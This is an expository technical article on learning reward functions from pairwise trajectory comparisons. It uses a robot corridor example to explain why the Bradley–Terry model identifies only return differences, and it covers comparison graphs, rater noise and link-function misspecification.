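# Learning rewards from trajectory comparisons: why only return differences can be identified

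## Trajectories, returns and learning from comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training machines on tasks whose goals are hard to write as formulas. A person watches two examples of the machine's behaviour and picks the better one. A program uses many such choices to estimate a reward function, which assigns a number to each step the machine takes, and the machine then learns to behave in ways that earn a high total. Researchers have trained simulated robots and game players this way, and developers of large language models use a version of it to make their systems' answers closer to what people want. A choice between two examples carries less information than a pair of scores would, because under the usual statistical model its probability depends only on the difference between the two totals. Mathematical analysis can show fairly exactly how much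 of the reward function can be recovered from such choices, and whether the missing part affects the machine's behaviour.

### A robot walks to a door

A robot is in a corridor, three cells away from a door. At each time step it can drive forward or wait. Driving moves it forward one cell with probability 0.8; otherwise its wheels slip and it stays where it is. An episode, which is one run of the task, ends when the robot reaches the door. The robot's position is its state, and driving and waiting are its actions. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, so the task is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning.

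The setting also needs a reward function r(s, a, s′), which assigns a number to each step from a state s by an action a to a next state s′. The robot receives a reward of −1 for every step, plus 5 for the step that reaches the door.

A trajectory, written τ, is the complete sequence of states and actions from the start of an episode to its end. Its return R(τ) is the sum of the rewards along it. If the robot drives straight to the door without slipping, its rewards are −1, −1 and 4, and the return is 2. If it first waits for one tick and then does the same, the rewards are −1, −1, −1 and 4, and the return is 1. Many treatments discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

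R(τ) = r(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ r(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² r(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

With γ = 0.9, the two returns fall to 1.34 and about 0.21, because the reward at the door comes late. The examples below use γ = 1, which makes the return a plain sum of the rewards.

A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The same policy can produce a good trajectory on one run and a poor one on the next, depending on how often the wheels slip, so the usual measure of a policy is its expected return, the average of R(τ) over the trajectories it produces:

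J(π) = E[R(τ)], where τ comes from running π.

A robot that always drives needs 1/0.8 = 1.25 steps per cell on average, so it takes 3.75 steps to reach the door and its expected return is 5 − 3.75 = 1.25. A robot that tosses a fair coin at each step to choose between driving and waiting needs 7.5 steps on average, so its expected return is 5 − 7.5 = −2.5. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the machine receives the reward after each step and searches by trial and error for a policy with the highest expected return.

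### Why people compare

The reward function for the corridor took one sentence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of harder tasks. Nobody knows quite how to write a reward function for either in terms of a robot's sensors, and a simple stand-in often produces behaviour that earns a high return but isn't what anyone wanted. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that designing a reward function takes a good deal of knowledge about the particular task.

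One way around the difficulty is to demonstrate the task and let the machine infer the reward. That requires a person who can perform the task or steer the machine through it. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, considered swarms of robots, where the expert knows how the swarm as a whole should behave but can neither demonstrate that behaviour nor say what reward any single robot should get. Such an expert can often still watch two attempts and rank them.

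Christiano and colleagues reported from experience that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent numerical scores, especially on tasks involving continuous movement. They also ran a test with simulated answers, in which one reward model learned from comparisons of short clips and another learned directly from each clip's true total reward. On simulated robots, comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied a great deal, which made the totals hard to predict. On Atari video games, where the researchers had reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better. The main reason to use comparisons is therefore that people find them easier to make, though they also help the learning program in some tasks.

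People usually compare segments rather than whole trajectories. A segment is a finite piece that can begin and end anywhere in an episode. In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the clips lasted one to two seconds; longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. *PAWS* (2026), a recent method for learning from such data, also uses short segments of fixed length, on the grounds that reliable preferences over long trajectories are hard to obtain. Designs differ in whether both segments start from the same state. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli used a shared starting state in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. Christiano and colleagues dropped this requirement because a system cannot always be returned to a chosen state, so their raters had to compare clips that began in different situations.

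### From handwriting to language models

Statistical models of comparisons are much older than their use in machine learning. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, described how to place weights, handwriting specimens or children's drawings on a scale using only judgments of "more" and "less". He reasoned that an observer who judges the same pair twice may answer differently, so the proportion of answers each way helps to show how far apart the two items are. He also noted that the origin of such a scale is arbitrary. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a closely related model for chess players in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023). Bradley's interest came from taste tests, where there is no natural measuring scale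 and it is best to offer few samples at a time because palates tire.

Around 2012, several groups brought comparisons into reinforcement learning. In *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) proposed a formal framework and argued that in many real tasks numerical rewards are either unavailable or made up arbitrarily to suit the algorithm. Akrour and colleagues showed that a couple of dozen rankings could yield a competent policy on two small test problems, one of them a simulated cancer treatment. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues applied the approach to large neural networks. With 700 human comparisons per task, their system performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. With 900 comparisons, gathered in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips.

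Comparisons were later used to train language models. There the prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action, so a trajectory may be only one step long. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a user who asks for the name of the South African president. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the position may have changed since its training, and the user prefers this second answer. They observe that comparing two responses is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

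### The Bradley–Terry model and the loss

A preference model is a rule that gives the probability that a person prefers one trajectory to another. In the original Bradley–Terry model each item i has a positive "worth" wᵢ, and the probability that a judge chooses i over j is wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ). To apply it to behaviour, let the worth of a trajectory be the exponential of its return:

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = exp R(τ₁) / (exp R(τ₁) + exp R(τ₂)) = σ(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

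The symbol ≻ means "is preferred to". The logistic function σ is the model's link function, which turns a return difference into a choice probability. Equal returns give a probability of one half. A difference of 1, as between the two walks to the door, gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other. The formula also applies to segments, with each segment's return in place of R(τ). Thurstone's model has the same structure but uses the cumulative normal distribution in place of σ. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually fit data about equally well.

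These formulas describe people only under certain assumptions, some of which are doubtful. Human raters make mistakes even on obvious pairs, so Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance of a random answer to the model. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge a segment by the quality of the decisions in it rather than by its total reward. The model also assumes that a single reward function explains all the answers. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, describes an early example in which two tasters compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. One taster chose the first diet in one of ten comparisons, and the other chose it in seven of ten. Their pooled answers gave no sign that the diets differed, although each taster had marked preferences.

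Given a set of answers, the learner looks for a reward function r̂ that makes them probable. For each pair let μ₁ be 1 if the person chose τ₁ and 0 if the person chose τ₂, let μ₂ be 1 − μ₁, and let both be one half for a tie. The cross-entropy loss is

L(r̂) = −Σ [μ₁ log P̂(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) + μ₂ log P̂(τ₂ ≻ τ₁)],

where the sum runs over all the pairs in the data and P̂ is the Bradley–Terry probability under r̂. Lowering this loss is the same as raising the likelihood of the answers.

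Suppose a person compares τ₁, the direct walk to the door, with τ₂, the walk with one wait, and prefers τ₁. A candidate reward function that gives −1 per step and 5 at the door assigns returns of 2 to τ₁ and 1 to τ₂. The predicted probability of the person's answer is σ(2 − 1) = 0.731, and the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313, using natural logarithms. A second candidate that gives 0.5 per step and nothing at the door assigns returns of 1.5 and 2. It predicts the same answer with probability σ(1.5 − 2) = 0.378, for a loss of 0.974, so the first candidate fits the answer better.

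Now suppose the person sees the pair a hundred times and chooses the direct walk 73 times. The average loss is about 0.58 for the first candidate and about 0.84 for the rival. No reward function can push the average much below 0.58, because the person does not always make the same choice. The loss is lowest exactly when the predicted probability equals the observed frequency of 0.73.

The learner searches within a function class, the set of functions it can consider. In the corridor, this might be every reward function of the form "a for each step and b for reaching the door". For a neural network, it is every function the network can compute with some setting of its weights.

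### What unlimited answers would settle

A feature of the reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely, assuming the preference model is right. Knox and colleagues formalize this by imagining a dataset in which every possible pair of segments of a given length appears infinitely often, each time with an answer drawn from the preference model. They ask whether every reward function that minimizes the loss on this dataset has the same optimal policies as the one that generated the answers. This is a weaker requirement than recovering the reward function itself, and it concerns the preference model rather than the learning algorithm.

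In the corridor example, what can be learned about the reward depends on whether the person compares complete trajectories or segments. With a reward of a per step and b at the door, the direct walk has return 3a + b and the walk with one wait has return 4a + b. Their difference is −a, so enough answers will determine a to any desired precision. The bonus b occurs once in every complete trajectory and cancels from every comparison, so bonuses of 5 and 50 lead to the same predicted answers. If the person instead compares segments, such as a two-step clip that ends at the door and another that ends short of it, the returns differ by b, which makes the bonus identifiable.

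Uncertainty from too little data is a separate problem from unidentifiability. In a taste test that Bradley analyses, 372 comparisons of four versions of a product gave an estimated worth of 0.108 for the first version, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.080 to 0.137. More comparisons would narrow this interval, but they could not determine the scale of the worths, because doubling all four would leave every choice probability unchanged. Bradley and Terry therefore set the scale by convention, requiring the worths to add up to 1.

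Learning can also fail when there are many answers but they come from the wrong situations. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the beginning of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. On the table-tennis game Pong, the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. Collecting fresh comparisons during training addressed that problem. Optimisation can fail too. A training run may stop at a reward function whose loss is well above the lowest in its class, and a longer run or a different starting point may then find a better one. Neither fresh comparisons nor better optimisation helps when a feature is not identifiable. The bonuses of 5 and 50 have the same loss on every set of complete walks to the door, so even perfect optimisation would not favour one over the other.

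*Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) describes each answer as giving the learner one bit, and the learner can in principle gather any number of bits. Suppose a person compares every possible pair of trajectories arbitrarily many times, and the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Which features of the reward function could the learner identify from those answers?

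## Why comparisons reveal return differences and not levels

Even with unlimited comparisons, a learner could find only the difference in return between any two trajectories, not the return of either one, because adding the same constant to every trajectory's return leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. If two return functions differ by anything other than a constant, they give different choice probabilities for at least one pair of trajectories, and enough comparisons of that pair would tell them apart.

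### Adding a constant changes no answer

Take any return function R and add the same constant c to every return, so that R′(τ) = R(τ) + c. For any two trajectories,

R′(τ₁) − R′(τ₂) = (R(τ₁) + c) − (R(τ₂) + c) = R(τ₁) − R(τ₂).

R and R′ give the link function the same input for each pair of trajectories, so the choice probability is the same under both. If the answers are independent, the likelihood of a dataset is the product of their probabilities, so R and R′ fit every dataset equally well. The argument requires only that the link function's input is a return difference, so it holds for Thurstone's model as well as the logistic one, and even for a link that the learner doesn't know.

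Prior opinions about the level don't help either. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's prior probability by its likelihood. R and R′ have equal likelihoods, so their relative probability stays the same no matter how many answers we collect. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm that estimates a reward model for convenience, but they state all its guarantees in terms of the comparison function σ(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)), which is the same for R and R′.

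### Exact probabilities give every difference

For the converse, suppose a person has compared τ₁ with τ₂ so often that the learner knows the choice probability p exactly. If the link function F is known and strictly increasing, only one return difference could have produced p:

R(τ₁) − R(τ₂) = F⁻¹(p).

For the logistic link, the inverse is log(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds of the choice. For Thurstone's model, it is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

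Now let R and R′ be any two return functions that give the same choice probability for every pair, and pick some trajectory τ₀ as a reference. Inverting the link gives R′(τ) − R′(τ₀) = R(τ) − R(τ₀) for every τ. Rearranging gives R′(τ) = R(τ) + c, where c = R′(τ₀) − R(τ₀) is the same number whichever τ we choose. The two functions differ by a return shift and in no other way. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use this argument for complete trajectories: comparisons with an arbitrary reference recover every relative return, but not the return of the reference itself. (Many different step rewards can add up to the same returns, which is a further ambiguity.)

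Recovering the sizes of return differences from comparisons requires stronger assumptions than showing that a constant added to every return cancels. If a person always picks the better trajectory, whether it is better by 0.1 or by 100, the link is a step function with no inverse, and the learner can learn only the order of the returns. Skalse and colleagues therefore rank noisy comparisons as more informative than noiseless ones, but they add that this depends heavily on the noise having the assumed form.

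### Three walks to the door

In the corridor, the direct walk has a return of 2, the walk with one wait has 1, and a walk with two waits has 0. The Bradley–Terry model gives these probabilities:

| Comparison | Return difference | Choice probability | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct walk over one wait | 1 | 0.731 | 2.72 |
| One wait over two waits | 1 | 0.731 | 2.72 |
| Direct walk over two waits | 2 | 0.881 | 7.39 |

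Raising the bonus at the door from 5 to 105 changes the returns to 102, 101 and 100 but leaves every entry in the table the same. Doubling the original returns to 4, 2 and 0 would change the table, because the direct walk would beat one wait with probability 0.881 and two waits with probability 0.982.

Adding a constant to every return multiplies all of Bradley and Terry's worths by the same factor. *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) treats two lists of worths as the same if one is a multiple of the other.

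The last row of the table follows from the two above it, since 2.72 × 2.72 = 7.39. Odds multiply along a chain of comparisons, so log-odds add:

R(τ₁) − R(τ₃) = [R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)] + [R(τ₂) − R(τ₃)].

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note in *ResponseRank* that if someone strongly prefers A to C but only weakly prefers A to B, we can infer without asking that they prefer B to C. They also point out that, in practice, a single choice shows only the direction of a preference, not its strength. Exact choice probabilities are an idealisation. A learner that sees each pair once has to infer the size of the differences from the pattern of choices across many pairs.

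Additivity also limits which sets of answers the model can describe. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that n items have n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities, but the model has only n − 1 free parameters. For 100 trajectories, that is 4,950 probabilities from 99 parameters. Suppose people preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.731. Each preference would have log-odds of 1, so the three would add up to 3, but the three corresponding return differences always add up to 0. No return function could reproduce those answers, so there would be no return differences to recover from them.

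### The loss has one flat direction

The missing constant also has no effect on the loss. Suppose the person compares each pair of walks equally often, and the observed frequencies match the table. With returns of 2, 1 and 0, the average cross-entropy loss is 0.510, the lowest possible value. Adding 1 to the direct walk's return alone raises the loss to 0.551, but adding 1 or even 1,000 to all three returns leaves it at 0.510.

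To see that no other direction is flat, change each return R(τᵢ) by a small amount vᵢ. Near the minimum, the loss rises by approximately

½ Σ nᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ) (vᵢ − vⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over the compared pairs, nᵢⱼ is the number of times the person compared the pair and pᵢⱼ is the choice probability. No term can be negative. The sum is zero only if vᵢ = vⱼ for every compared pair, and when chains of comparisons link all the trajectories, this forces all the changes to be equal. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) states the same fact in terms of the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how sharply the data pin down each combination of parameters. That matrix has exactly one zero eigenvalue, and it belongs to the direction in which every item moves by the same amount. A thousand times more data would make the other directions a thousand times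 steeper and leave this one flat.

Statisticians therefore choose a level by convention. Some make the returns add up to zero, which gives the three walks 1, 0 and −1. Others set one item's return to zero; if that item is the direct walk, the returns are 0, −1 and −2. According to Fang and colleagues, any condition that sets a weighted sum of the returns to zero will work, provided that the weights don't add up to zero. Adding c to every return changes the weighted sum by c times the total weight, so exactly one value of c satisfies the condition. The condition R(τ₁) − R(τ₂) = 0 doesn't fix the level, because its weights, 1 and −1, add up to zero. It is also false here, since the two walks have different returns.

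The economist Gao (2026) discusses this kind of choice in general terms. A normalisation picks one model from each class of models that we can't distinguish using the data. A quantity is independent of the normalisation only if it is the same for every model in the class. The return difference of 1 between the direct walk and the walk with one wait is the same throughout the class, but the direct walk's return of 2 is not.

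### Trajectories that nobody compared

People never compare every pair of trajectories. The comparisons they do make form a comparison graph, with a dot for each trajectory and a line between any two they have compared. If a path of lines joins two trajectories, the learner can add up the return differences along it to get the difference between those two. Fang and colleagues mention the problem of ranking current tennis players together with past legends. Two players whose careers never overlapped can still get comparable ratings through opponents whose careers overlapped with both.

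Connecting 1,000 trajectories takes only 999 of the 499,500 possible comparisons if they form a chain. Choosing pairs at random typically takes more. Fang and colleagues give log n / n as the share of pairs at which a random graph typically becomes connected, which here is about 0.7%, or some 3,450 pairs. With finite data, estimates across a long chain are also less precise. If the links have independent errors of equal variance, the estimated difference across ten links has ten times the variance of the estimate across one.

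When the graph has separate parts, each part has its own undetermined constant. Suppose people compare the direct walk with the walk that has one wait, and compare a walk with two waits with one that has three, but make no comparison across these groups. The true returns are 2 and 1 in one group and 0 and −1 in the other. Assigning 2 and 1 to the first group and 50 and 49 to the second fits just as well, so the learner can't tell whether waiting twice is better than not waiting. In general, if n trajectories form K connected parts, K constants are undetermined and n − K independent differences are identifiable. *Marginal minimization and sup-norm expansions in perturbed optimization* (2025) states that the analyst needs one extra condition per connected part. Comparing even one pair across two parts often enough to learn its choice probability would merge them.

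This count assumes that the return of each trajectory is a separate unknown. If the learner assumes instead that every step earns a and reaching the door earns b, comparisons within one group reveal that a = −1, and the same a applies to the other group. The learner can then calculate the difference in return between the direct walk and the walk with two waits, although nobody compared trajectories across the groups. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model with Parametric Multivariate Utility* (2026) shows that this is possible for a general family of models in which items share parameters. However, the link between the groups is only as reliable as the assumption about rewards that creates it. The bonus b, which sets the overall level of return for complete walks, still cancels.

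### When no finite estimate exists

Identifiability concerns what can be learned from unlimited data. With a finite set of answers, there may also be no maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning no set of returns that makes the observed answers most probable. For example, if the direct walk wins every one of its comparisons, raising its return always makes those answers more probable, so no finite return is the best estimate. This can happen even when the comparison graph is fully connected and the level is fixed by convention.

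Ford found the exact condition in 1957, in *Solution of a Ranking Problem from Binary Comparisons*. However we divide the items into two groups, some item in each group must beat some item in the other at least once. Hunter explains that if there are no comparisons between the groups, the data give no basis for rating one against the other, and if one group wins them all, doubling the worths of its members always raises the likelihood. Equivalently, if we draw an arrow from winner to loser for every answer, there must be a path along the arrows from each item to every other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) confirms that the condition is necessary and sufficient under any of the usual conventions for the level.

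The three walks show how demanding this condition can be. If a person compares each pair once, it holds only when the answers form a cycle, which happens about 13% of the time under the true returns. In the other 87%, at least one estimated difference is infinite. With ten comparisons per pair, the chance of failure drops to about 2%. More comparisons fix this problem, because a trajectory whose true probability of winning is 0.881 will eventually lose, but they cannot determine the missing constant.

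A common remedy for small datasets is a ridge penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared returns to the loss and guarantees a finite estimate. Among return functions that differ only by a constant, the penalty selects the one whose returns average zero, because it has the smallest sum of squares. The level of the estimated returns therefore comes from the penalty and is not evidence about the person's preferences.

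### One constant for each context

In the usual training of language models, raters compare answers to the same prompt. No line in the comparison graph then joins answers to different prompts, so every prompt forms at least one part of its own. Write R(x, y) for the return of answer y to prompt x, and let c(x) be any function of the prompt. If R′(x, y) = R(x, y) + c(x), then for two answers to the same prompt

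R′(x, y₁) − R′(x, y₂) = R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂).

When raters compare only answers to the same prompt, the unknown constant can be different for every prompt. Suppose two answers to a request for a recipe have returns of 2 and 0, and two answers to a medical question have returns of 1 and −1. In both cases raters choose the better answer with probability 0.881, and adding 10 to both medical returns doesn't change that probability. The learner can infer which answer to each prompt is better and by how much, but not whether the better recipe has a higher return than the better medical answer. With 1,000 prompts and four answers to each, there are 4,000 returns. Raters' choices can determine 3,000 independent differences between them, which leaves 1,000 constants undetermined.

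A neural network that scores all the answers with the same weights doesn't remove these constants. Fang and colleagues note that a shared reward function allows predictions for new prompts and answers. But the network takes both the prompt and the answer as input, so unless something restricts it, it can add any amount that depends only on the prompt to its scores.

The same reasoning applies to robots that start in different places. Skalse and colleagues allow comparisons between complete trajectories with different initial states, so their result leaves only a single constant undetermined. If people compared only trajectories with the same initial state, each initial state would have its own constant. Shi and colleagues avoid the issue by starting every episode in the same state.

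### The same rule in economics and measurement

Economists reached the same rule through the theory of discrete choice. In this theory, a person choosing between a car and a bus assigns each a utility, which is the sum of a part the analyst can model and a random part, and takes the option with the higher total. Adding the same amount to both totals can't change which is higher, so only differences in utility affect choices. A model with J options may therefore include constants for how much people generally like each option, but at most J − 1 of them can be free. A commuter's income is analogous to a prompt. If it adds equally to the utility of car and bus, it cancels, so it can affect the predicted choice only by changing the difference between them.

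If the random parts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, this theory yields the Bradley–Terry model for two options. With more than two, the probability of picking option i is exp(Rᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(Rⱼ) over all the options. Adding c to every return multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by exp(c), so the probability stays the same. Skalse and colleagues prove that no other change to the returns leaves all these probabilities unchanged. Asking raters to choose among ten answers instead of two can provide more information per question about return differences, but not about the level of the returns.

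*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) calls scales without a natural zero interval scales. Open Measure's *Interval Scale (Dictionary Entry)* reproduces its example of Centigrade and Fahrenheit, whose zeros people chose for convenience. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals a rise from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, since the same temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees in Fahrenheit. Both the unit and the zero of an interval scale can change. When returns are learned through a known link, the link fixes the unit, so only the zero can change. This is like converting Celsius to Kelvin, which adds 273.15 to every reading and keeps the size of the degree.

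### When one value is already known

The Kelvin scale has a physically meaningful zero, and returns can have a fixed zero too if the learner has information beyond the comparisons. Suppose it already knows that the walk with two waits has a return of exactly 0. The comparisons show that the direct walk is better by 2, so the direct walk's return is 2. This is consistent with the proof, because R and R + 100 still fit the comparisons equally well, and it is the extra information that rules out R + 100.

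Skalse and colleagues show that if people can compare segments of any length, their answers determine the reward of every possible step, with no unknown constant. The proof compares a one-step segment with an empty segment, whose return is known to be 0 because a sum with no terms is 0. The log-odds of preferring the step therefore equal its reward. In the corridor, a person would choose an ordinary step over no step with probability 0.269 and the final step to the door over no step with probability 0.982. These probabilities give log-odds of −1 and 4, which are the two steps' rewards, so the bonus at the door must be 5.

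People probably could not answer such a question reliably. A rater asked to compare a moment of driving with "nothing" may picture the robot standing still, but waiting earns −1, like any other step away from the door. The rater would then choose each option half the time, and the learner would conclude that driving earns 0, making its estimate for every ordinary step 1 too high. Skalse and colleagues attribute the result to the very flexible comparisons it permits. Many experiments instead compare clips of equal length, which provide no such zero point because adding a constant to every step's reward changes both returns by the same amount and leaves their difference unchanged.

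A zero in the training procedure can represent a return difference rather than a known return. Kaufmann and colleagues use signals such as response times to rank comparisons by how strong the preference seems, and they add an artificial "anchor" to each ranking with a score of 0, which represents indifference, or a return difference of zero. Adding 100 to every return leaves all the scores in the ranking unchanged, so even good information about the strength of preferences doesn't determine the level of the returns.

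Knowing one answer's true return also determines only the returns of answers connected to that answer in the comparison graph. If the learner knows the true return of one recipe, it can work out the returns of all the other answers to that request, but not those of the medical answers. With 1,000 prompts and comparisons only within each, it would need 1,000 known returns, one per prompt, or some further assumption that relates returns across prompts.

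## What the size of a difference depends on

The log-odds of a choice equal the return difference only if the logistic link is correct. A learner infers the size of the difference from how often people pick the worse option, using an assumption about why they do so. If that assumption is wrong, the unknown constant still cancels, but the estimated differences can have the wrong proportions and sometimes the wrong sign.

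### An unknown noise level

The Bradley–Terry model can include a noise parameter β:

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = σ(β(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂))).

A large β describes a careful rater, and β = 0 describes one who chooses at random. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) treats β as a measure of annotators' ability. If the scores are normally distributed and β times their standard deviation is 1, annotators label about 67.5% of pairs correctly.

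In the corridor, the probability that people choose the direct walk over the walk with one wait is 0.731. A difference of 1 with β = 1 gives this probability, and so does a difference of 10 with β = 0.1, so only the product of β and the difference is identifiable. The calculations so far have used β = 1 by convention. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes this convention explicit. It derives the Bradley–Terry model from a more general one, and one of its assumptions is a logistic noise scale of exactly 1.

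If the same β applies to every comparison, not knowing its value doesn't affect the choice of policy. Multiplying every return by the same positive number multiplies every policy's expected return by that number, so the same policy remains best. Knox and colleagues therefore mostly ignore the noise parameter, though they note that the scale of the reward can matter when the training loss contains other terms. A single pair of trajectories with a known, nonzero return difference would determine the scale.

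But people differ in how carefully they judge. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) analyses a perception experiment in which 25 participants made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars. Because the experimenters had set the true differences, each participant's β could be estimated from their choices. The estimates ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. Suppose half the raters in the corridor have the lowest of these values, half have the highest, and all of them agree on the returns. Their pooled answers have log-odds of 1.23 for a difference of 1 and 1.76 for a difference of 2. Under a single logistic link, the log-odds for two steps of 1 should add up to 2.46, so no return function fits the pooled answers.

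### Why mistakes carry information

If a rater never makes a mistake, the answers reveal only the order of the returns. Such a rater always chooses the direct walk over a walk with one wait or two, so returns of 2, 1.9 and −50 fit the answers as well as 2, 1 and 0. A rater who makes mistakes at the Bradley–Terry rate chooses the direct walk about 73 times out of 100 over one wait and 88 times over two, which shows how much larger the second difference is.

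Skalse and colleagues work out how much information about rewards is lost when the comparisons contain no mistakes. Bradley–Terry comparisons of segments of any length would reveal every step's reward, but noiseless comparisons of the same segments reveal less, and how much less depends on the environment. In some environments, they determine all the rewards up to a common positive factor. In others, they determine only the order of the rewards and whether each one is positive, negative or zero.

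Segments of different lengths make the better case possible. In the corridor, a noiseless rater would be indifferent between a single wait, worth −1, and five waits followed by the step to the door, worth −5 + 4. This tie shows that the final step makes up for exactly four waits, but not how large the penalty for a wait is.

More noise does not always make the return difference easier to measure. When β is known, one answer carries Fisher information β²p(1 − p) about the return difference, where p is the choice probability. The table uses this formula to estimate how many answers it takes to measure a difference of 1 with a standard error of 0.1.

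| β | Probability of choosing the better walk | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | about 40,000 |
| 1 | 0.731 | about 510 |
| 2.4 | 0.917 | about 230 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | about 22,000 |

At β = 0.1 the answers are nearly random. At β = 10 the rater picks the worse walk about once in 22,000 answers, so the learner needs about that many answers to see one mistake. The most informative rater for this pair is right about 92% of the time.

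### A gamble that order cannot settle

Knowing the order of outcomes is enough to choose the best action when each action has a certain outcome, but not always when outcomes depend on chance. Knox and colleagues describe a task with two actions. The safe one always earns 0. The risky one loses 10 half the time and wins some amount w the other half. If w is 11, the risky action has an expected return of 0.5 and is the better choice. If w is 9, its expected return is −0.5 and the safe action is better. In both cases, a noiseless rater who compares the three outcomes prefers winning to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to losing, so the learner can't tell from these preferences which action is better.

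If people's answers had Bradley–Terry noise, a learner could in principle tell whether w is 9 or 11. With β = 1, a person would choose the safe outcome over the win about once in 8,100 answers if w is 9, and once in 59,900 if w is 11. A learner would need tens of thousands of answers to tell these rates apart. With β = 0.1, a person would choose the win with probability 0.711 if w is 9 and 0.750 if w is 11, and a few thousand answers would be plenty.

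The learner can also get the missing information by asking about the gamble itself. One noiseless choice between the risky action and the safe one shows whether w is above or below 10. The learner can find w exactly by varying the chance of winning until the rater is indifferent. This happens at a chance of 10/(10 + w), which is 47.6% for a win of 11 and 52.6% for a win of 9.

This is the idea behind von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility from the 1940s. An ordinal utility function only ranks outcomes, while a cardinal one also ranks lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, by their expected utility. If someone's choices between lotteries meet certain consistency conditions, they determine a cardinal utility function up to its zero and its unit. In the gamble, outcomes worth −10, 0 and 11 are therefore equivalent to outcomes worth 0, 1 and 2.1. Skalse and colleagues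 apply this idea to trajectories. They show that noiseless preferences between distributions of trajectories determine the return function up to an added constant and a positive factor, neither of which affects the best policy. These comparisons are harder for the rater, who must weigh probabilities as well as outcomes. Knox and colleagues get similar information with a regret model, which assumes that people already judge decisions rather than their results.

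Even in a deterministic task, the order of people's preferences may also not identify the best behavior if they compare only short segments. Knox and colleagues prove this with a small example. Suppose a machine can leave a room either in one step that earns −3 or by a detour of two steps with equal rewards. If each detour step earns −1, the detour is better because its return is −2. If each earns −2, the detour is worse because its return is −4. In both cases, a noiseless rater who compares single steps prefers a detour step to the direct exit.

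A version of the gamble arises for language models because they answer many prompts. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) considers two policies that differ on only two prompts, with each policy better on one of them. Say the first policy writes the better recipe and the second gives the better medical answer. Knowing which answer is better on each prompt isn't enough to tell which policy is better overall. If the recipes differ by 2 in reward, the medical answers differ by 1 and the two prompts are equally common, the first policy is ahead by 0.5 on average. The constant for each prompt cancels, but the result depends on the sizes of the differences. The paper's remedy is to ask people how much they would pay for the better answer.

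### The wrong link

Suppose people follow Thurstone's model, which uses a cumulative normal link, and the three walks have returns of 2, 1 and 0. They choose the direct walk over one wait with probability 0.841 and over two waits with probability 0.977. A learner that assumes a logistic link converts these probabilities into return differences of 1.67 and 3.76. Because the returns are evenly spaced, the second difference should be twice the first, or 3.34, so no return function fits exactly.

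The learner can still find the best compromise, which places neighbouring walks 1.73 apart if people compare each pair equally often. This Bradley–Terry fit predicts probabilities of 0.849 for neighbouring walks and 0.969 for the widest pair. It gets the order right and, because the walks are evenly spaced, the proportions too, so only the unit is wrong. The error is also hard to detect, because even if the two smaller differences were known exactly, it would take about a thousand answers on the widest pair to show, at two standard errors, that the probability is higher than the logistic model allows.

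In other cases, the choice of link changes the best policy. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) describes a task with three final states, where people prefer the first to the second with probability 0.7, the second to the third with probability 0.8, and the first to the third with probability 0.903. A logistic link fits these probabilities with returns of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A piecewise linear link, with a gentler slope for differences beyond 0.3, fits them equally well with returns of 0.2, 0 and −0.3.

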